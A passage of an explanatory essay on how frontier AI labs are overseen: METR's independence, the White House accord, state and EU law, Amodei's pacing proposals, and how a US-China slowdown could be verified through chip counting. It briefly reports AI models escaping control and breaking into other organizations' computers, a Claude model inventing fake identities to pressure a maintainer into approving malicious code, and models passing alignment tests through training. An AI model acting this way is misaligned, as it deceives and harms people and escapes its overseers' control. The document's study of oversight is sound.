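The comparison with Enron is less exact than Karpf makes it sound. The law required Enron, like every listed American company, to have its accounts audited, so Andersen wasn't a voluntary evaluator. The trouble was that Enron chose its auditor and paid it very well. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and creating a public board to inspect the auditors. METR takes no fee, so it lacks Andersen's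 strongest reason to please the company it evaluates. But unlike Enron, which had to have an auditor, Anthropic can choose to do without METR.

Anthropic's other large partner fits Karpf's comparison better. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic can easily afford its share, which is about 0.3% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate. Accenture also helps large businesses use Claude, and the two companies announced a joint business group for this in December 2025. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its business is only a small part of Accenture's, but an accounting firm with similar ties to a client could not legally audit that client without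 close scrutiny. Anthropic concedes that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

Karpf also predicts a revolving door, in which someone who sits beside Anthropic's staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much eventually applies for a job there. This nearly happened with METR's November assessment. One member of the team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. Bank regulation bars senior examiners from working for a bank they examined for a year after they leave the agency, and AI evaluators could adopt the same rule by contract.

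### How independent is METR?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models. It discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from the audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars.

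Gyges then traces the donations behind METR. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from people who invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky, its former chief executive, now works at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organization that METR split off from, as well as a RAND programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the RAND money would end up, but admits having no proof.

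METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, has never taken funding from AI companies, and can't accept gifts made by those companies' employees or at their direction. It publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts that remain. This is a good answer to the charge of direct payment. The tokens are also less damning than they sound, because nobody can test a model without using it, though METR also uses them for its own research and engineering. The policy doesn't address the point about foundations whose wealth depends on Anthropic's success, and no policy can remove existing friendships.

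In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale, but couldn't have made such an operation hard to shut down. The report didn't need the companies' approval, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of the companies could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out.

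METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The missing comparisons matter because the premise "we are more careful than they are" is a comparison, and an evaluator that has been inside four companies is better placed than almost anyone to judge it.

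Independence can't solve every problem with these reports. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people are talking about "auditing" too early. Financial auditors compare a company's books with established accounting rules. AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that can be checked this way, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests.

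Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, raised related problems at a conference reported by EconoTimes. Evaluators who use different methods can't compare their results, and repeating another evaluator's test may require access to the model's parameters. Agents also depend on the software around the model, so an evaluator who tests only the model can miss abilities that the finished agent has. For now, even the most independent evaluator can offer little more than an expert opinion, though that opinion is still useful when it comes from someone who owns no shares in the company.

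### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The text, which is about a page long without the signatures, asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

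1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they weren't supposed to reach.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
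4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks arrange their internal controls in much the same way, and each layer is sensible. The fourth layer could have helped at OpenAI. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff. Some months later, the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers. If the staff who raised those warnings had reported to a committee of the board, the executives couldn't have ended the matter by themselves.

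The auditor examines whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company whose controls were meant to do very little can still get a clean report. The accord sets no minimum standard, and the audit reports go to the company's own board. It creates no new legal requirement, though according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

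### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must send the state summaries of the risk from models they use internally. They may not punish employees who report a serious danger.

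Before SB 53 required companies to follow their safety frameworks, a company that broke its own safety policy risked only embarrassment. Now the state's attorney general can take it to court. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied it. But a company may still replace its framework with a weaker one if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly withdrew its unconditional pledge to pause.

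The law has other gaps. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone or if the model deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify. Safe Superintelligence plans to sell nothing until it has a superintelligence, and without revenue it would be exempt from the law's main duties.

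New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first passed, it would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The final law omits that prohibition, but it still gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

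The European Union has much stronger powers. Its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, and it can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, and take a model off the European market. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which normally requires outside evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused but is still bound by the law. The Commission's authority comes from its control of the European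 market, so it can't easily stop an American company from training a model in Texas and using it only there.

Governments also test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the companies and can't block a release. The institute found the unauthorized attacks by GPT-6 Astra, which shows that it will publish bad news about a company that cooperates with it. Testing is also risky. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, a Claude model in one of the institute's tests invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real harm.

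In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of the strongest models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* points out that Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety 17 months earlier. A president can end such a review as easily as Anthropic can end METR's visit. The review may be less voluntary in practice, if VandeHei is right that the administration has rejected several unreleased models.

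| Arrangement | Who appoints the overseer? | Who pays? | What may it see? | What may it publish? | Can it stop training or a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | About as much as Anthropic's risk teams | Its findings, minus Anthropic's redactions | No |
| Outside auditor under the White House accord | In practice, the company | In practice, the company | What the company allows | No duty to publish; it reports to the board | No |
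| California's SB 53, in force | The state | The state | Frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Yearly summaries that name no company | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state | The state | Much the same | Yearly reports | No, but the state can seek fines |
| EU rules, in force | The European Commission | The EU | Documents and the model, on demand | Limited by trade secrecy | It can remove a model from the EU market |
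| British and American government testers | The government | Taxpayers | What companies agree to share | Selected results | Not formally |
| Bank examiners, for comparison | The regulator | Banks, through compulsory fees | Everything | Almost nothing | The regulator can order a bank to stop unsafe practices |

None of the AI arrangements gives an overseer clear legal power to stop a training run, even though the most dangerous stage may come before release.

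### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposal for federal legislation would go further. In his November essay, Amodei names five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the dangers of the models they sell, as some state law already requires.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Outsiders would test models and check the developer's work.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
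4. **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to build the next one. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would make pacing compulsory.

He would also let the government block risky training, which would change the last column of the table. The third principle would remove the main weakness of METR's position, since Anthropic could no longer dismiss all its evaluators. It would still matter a lot whether the law let companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

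Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge fits the first three principles best, because Anthropic already does most of what they require and a law would impose new costs mainly on its competitors. It fits the speed limit poorly, because a company that has just trained the world's strongest model loses the most by waiting 90 days to use it, while companies behind it can use that time to catch up. The details of the law could still favour the leading companies, for example by letting them design the tests, and Sacks would be right to look for that.

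A separate dispute is over whether Congress should override, or preempt, state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of preemption argue that a company can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules for one model, and that the federal government should handle dangers to the whole country. Opponents answer that Congress has passed no such rules itself, so overriding the state laws would leave Americans without any.

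OpenAI proposed a middle course in a June 2026 blueprint. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes it as a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The blueprint appeared in the same week as a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. Copying state laws would settle the content of the first federal rules, but companies and states could still disagree about whether California may add to them the following year.

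In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei writes that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every regulation. A company that wanted lenient rules to protect it would ask for the opposite, so this is some evidence against Sacks's charge. Karpf also wants companies held liable, though Amodei doesn't think liability alone is enough. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points, but would let federal law override state law on ordinary matters such as labelling AI-generated content.

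### Signs of an independent overseer

Nobody can observe an overseer's independence directly, so people have to infer it from what the overseer does when its findings are unwelcome. METR has published several unwelcome findings. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence didn't adequately support the claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim because of other evidence that had appeared since.

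The next, more serious criticism concerned Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development depend partly on whether AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But it finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which the public would not have learned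 from Anthropic's own report.

METR has criticized OpenAI too. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified the repairs.

In each of these reviews of Anthropic, METR criticized the company's evidence or its wording but accepted that the risk was low. Such criticism is some evidence that METR is independent, but a public objection to a release would be much stronger evidence if captured evaluators almost never object. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an independent evaluator would publish such criticism in 60% of its reviews and a captured one in 30%, since even a captured evaluator needs to look credible. Someone who began with even odds that METR was independent should then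 move to about 67% after one such review. Suppose also that an independent evaluator would publicly oppose 5% of releases and a captured one only 0.1%. A single objection would then raise the figure from 50% to 98%, while ten releases without one would lower it only to 38%, because most of them may have been fine. The absence of an objection so far therefore doesn't prove that METR is captured.

A release delayed against the company's wishes would be even better evidence, because it would show that the overseer had power as well as courage. OpenAI chose to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic chose to delay its next model. If the American government has turned back several models, that is the clearest case so far of an overseer overruling AI companies, but it happened in secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the officials were protecting the public or something else.

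How a company treats an evaluator after a damaging report would also be informative. Bot Mutiny notes METR's concern that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. If Anthropic renews METR's access after the November reviews and lets it resume the check on computing power, that will count in favour of both organizations. The six-week delay Anthropic announced on 30 November provides an earlier test. Amodei's definition of pacing includes outside evaluators confirming that companies have taken enough time over safety. In January METR could say publicly whether Anthropic has made enough progress to resume training, and if it says no, everyone will be able to see how Anthropic responds.

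## Agreements between rivals that can be checked

METR may be able to tell the public in January whether Anthropic has slowed down, but it can't tell Anthropic whether a laboratory in Hangzhou has. Doubts about whether rivals would slow down helped end Anthropic's pledge to pause, and Bessent bases his case against pausing on them. Verification lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. If it worked, it would remove the careful builder's main reason to continue, because a company that can confirm its rivals have stopped can no longer say that the technology is coming anyway.

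Verification can be imperfect, but it has to catch cheating before the cheater succeeds. Suppose a secret project needs twelve months to build a dangerous system, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it each month. The project then has about a 7% chance of staying hidden until it succeeds. With the same inspectors, a project that needs only three months has about a 51% chance.

### An agency to own the world's uranium

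In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory warned the American government that it couldn't keep the atomic bomb to itself. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had left Nazi Germany, led the group, which included Leo Szilard. The Franck Report, as it became known, argued that secrecy wouldn't prevent an arms race, because scientists in other countries knew the basic facts, and that buying up uranium wouldn't either, because the Soviet Union probably had some of its own. The scientists thought other countries might overcome America's head start within three or four years of first seeing the weapon, and the Soviet Union did so in four.

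Franck's group wanted an international agreement, and feared that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less likely to trust American proposals for one. They insisted that a paper agreement wouldn't be enough, because no country could stake its existence on other countries' signatures. Their options included rationing uranium ore, or letting countries mine as much as they liked but keeping exact accounts of where every pound went.

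After the war Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the problem. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its consultants, and Oppenheimer was the most influential scientist among them. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 rejected the obvious plan of banning atomic bombs and sending inspectors to each country's nuclear plants. A country that wants reactor fuel mines the same uranium as one that wants a bomb and processes it in much the same way, so an inspector would have to guess what the government meant to do with the product.

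The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do less dangerous work, such as medical research, themselves. A government that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the agreement whatever its reasons, so inspectors would only have to find the plant. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would have a clear warning and plants of their own.

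Part of the plan rested on a technical mistake. The consultants hoped that operators could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other forms of the same element, so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. That works fairly well for uranium but not for plutonium.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift and certain punishment for violators, and demanded a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Like the consultants, he wanted to introduce the system in stages. America would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only once the controls were working.

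Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls separately. The Soviet government objected that Baruch's plan kept the American monopoly. Foreign surveyors would search the Soviet Union for uranium and its bomb project would have to stop, while America still had bombs and would always know how to make more. Without a veto, a majority friendly to America could also decide whom to punish. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific.

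That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

The Soviet objection was fair, but America would have taken a large risk by destroying its bombs before anyone could check what Stalin was doing. Stalin might well have refused any version of the plan. His bomb project was already a priority, and its first reactor started up five days before the vote. Because the two sides never agreed on who should give something up first, inspectors never got to test whether the checks would work. An agreement on AI could fail for the same reason. If the leading country demands checks before it gives anything up, the country behind may see this as an attempt to protect the lead.

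### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. But the treaty provides for no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly enlarged its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that pretended to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and no foreign inspector had a right to visit. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted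 to the programme in 1992.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped, so its restraint did not persuade the people running the Soviet program.

Germ weapons are unusually hard to inspect for, because a vaccine factory can also grow them. Missiles are easier to inspect for. A 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles and let each side's inspectors watch former missile factories for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes X-raying large vehicles as they left. AI is closer to missiles than to germ weapons in how easily it can be inspected, as long as a frontier model needs thousands of expensive chips.

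### Counting the chips

The most detailed design for an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the text article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if America paused alone, and that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if China paused too. They therefore want every country to join.

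Their draft would forbid anyone to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. People could keep using existing models during the halt, which could last for decades.

Each country would first have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and move these clusters to declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site. Tracking them is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

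Old chips that a government wants to hide are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips from its size and electricity use, and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

### Checking what the chips compute

A data centre's declared chips could be running a finished model for customers, which the treaty allows, or training a forbidden one. Training requires the chips to exchange far more data with one another than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so inspectors could allow only slow connections between chips. They could also measure power, heat and network traffic, or ask the operator to declare every job and then repeat some to see whether the results match.

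Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, worked out a version of that last method in 2023. Each chip occasionally records a short code computed from the model parameters in its memory. The code doesn't reveal the parameters. Inspectors later examine a sample of chips, and the developer has to hand over a record of the training that produced each code. The inspectors repeat parts of this training and check that they get the same codes. If the developer had used the chips for a secret run and tried to hide it with false records, the codes wouldn't match.

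Little of the equipment needed to check such agreements is ready. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that countries could eventually combine six largely independent ways of checking compliance, but that engineers still had to build or properly test most of the technology. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers now working on it. Scher and colleagues expect chips secure enough for inspectors to monitor remotely to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or owners would have to switch the chips off.

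Under the AI draft, a country that suspects a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But a council would have to approve the request unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory, much like the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council vote to stop it. A refusal under the AI draft would at least be suspicious, and both countries could still spy on each other.

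The draft also relies on informants like Pasechnik. Governments would have to protect them from retaliation, disregard their non-disclosure agreements, and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But informants may come forward too late. Biopreparat had existed for about fifteen years when Pasechnik defected, and a secret AI project might need less than a year.

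Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would have serious drawbacks. America would give up its lead, inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it.

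### Slowing down in public

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, proposes an agreement that slows AI development without halting it. In its Plan A, a scenario set out in *AI 2040*, the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, in which neither America nor China has to worry about the other cutting corners and racing ahead.

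Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing, without a global regulator. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and checks would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

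Scher and colleagues propose banning research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. The AI Futures Project instead proposes publishing all AI research, so that nobody could get ahead through a secret discovery and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders.

Plan A also prepares for the agreement to fail. Each side would keep its newest computers where the other could destroy them, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". A government that broke the agreement could then expect to lose the chips it needed to benefit from breaking it. Lilienthal's consultants had a similar reason for proposing to spread nuclear plants among many countries.

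According to Rodriguez and Cox, the people who wrote the plan see a 5% to 20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance that it ends in catastrophe.

### How small can a dangerous project be?

Both plans assume that a dangerous project is too big to hide. If an H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 289 days on 10,000 chips and about 29 days on 100,000.

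| Size of training run | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ operations | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁴ operations | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| Finding the site, in Scher and colleagues' view | May be difficult | Unclear | Probably easy | Easy |

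If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations, inspectors have a good chance of detecting it. A hidden site with 1,000 H100 chips would need almost eight years, and one with 10,000 would have to stay hidden for most of a year. If 10²⁵ operations are enough, 1,000 H100s could train the model in 289 days. Newer chips are faster, so a hidden site would need fewer of them.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, with less than 10²⁶ operations. His figures make the inspectors' task look harder, because a treaty that only restricted runs above 10²⁶ would have missed these models. California's SB 53 has the same threshold, but a single model above it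 is enough to bring a company under the law.

The forum commenter backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on checking computing power. Plan A calls for publishing better training methods on the assumption that inspectors are monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less computing power than the plan assumes, some unmonitored clusters may already be large enough.

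In a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement is about most of the models, and that the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A treaty needs to account for how much computing power the dangerous abilities require. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ would still cover any model that used, say, a fifth of 10²⁶. But to enforce such a low limit, inspectors would have to find sites with only about a hundred chips.

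The problem also grows with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four, when 1,000 hidden H100s could train it in a month. They therefore want to ban research into better methods, although they say such bans are normally a bad idea. That ban would be much harder to check than a limit on chips, since a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it.

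Another agreement could limit what models have learned instead of the computation they used. In November 2026 Pachocki of OpenAI suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would promise not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, in which trainers reward useful behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of abilities, against 149 for o3. Loss also cannot be measured by satellite, so this limit would suit companies that already admit evaluators better than it would suit hostile governments.

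### What governments have agreed to

Some of the builders now want a way to slow down together. According to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

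The signers, who included senior executives, did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown became necessary. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz), OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. A company that endorses it gives up nothing until the tools exist and somebody uses them. Still, a company that wanted to keep "nobody can stop this" as an excuse would have had good reason not to sign.

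International coordination is the third step in Amodei's plan for pacing, but Lifland objects that Amodei's November essay mentions it only sparingly. He also estimates that the domestic steps would achieve little by themselves. In the AI Futures Project's model, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, but both delays are far shorter than the decade or so that Plan A proposes. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown" by America and China.

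Many Americans might support such an agreement. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. However, President Trump has rejected any global scheme for controlling AI. That seems to rule out an agency like the one Lilienthal's consultants designed, but it may not rule out a deal between two countries that each regulate their own companies.

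On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the US and China would hold a regular dialogue on "Super Intelligence" (Trump's preferred name for AI) and set up a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). But the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissals of the threat with Xi's remark that AI must develop under human control.

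An incident channel between two countries could prevent a disaster. If one country's AI agents escaped and broke into the other's networks, officials from the first country could explain before anyone mistook the intrusion for an attack. But the channel doesn't limit either country's training runs or give either a way to check on the other.

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. The ban did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. An AI agreement could likewise start with whatever is easiest to check. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might declare data centres with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following thirty. They also warn that a gradual start would give governments more time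 to hide smaller data centres.
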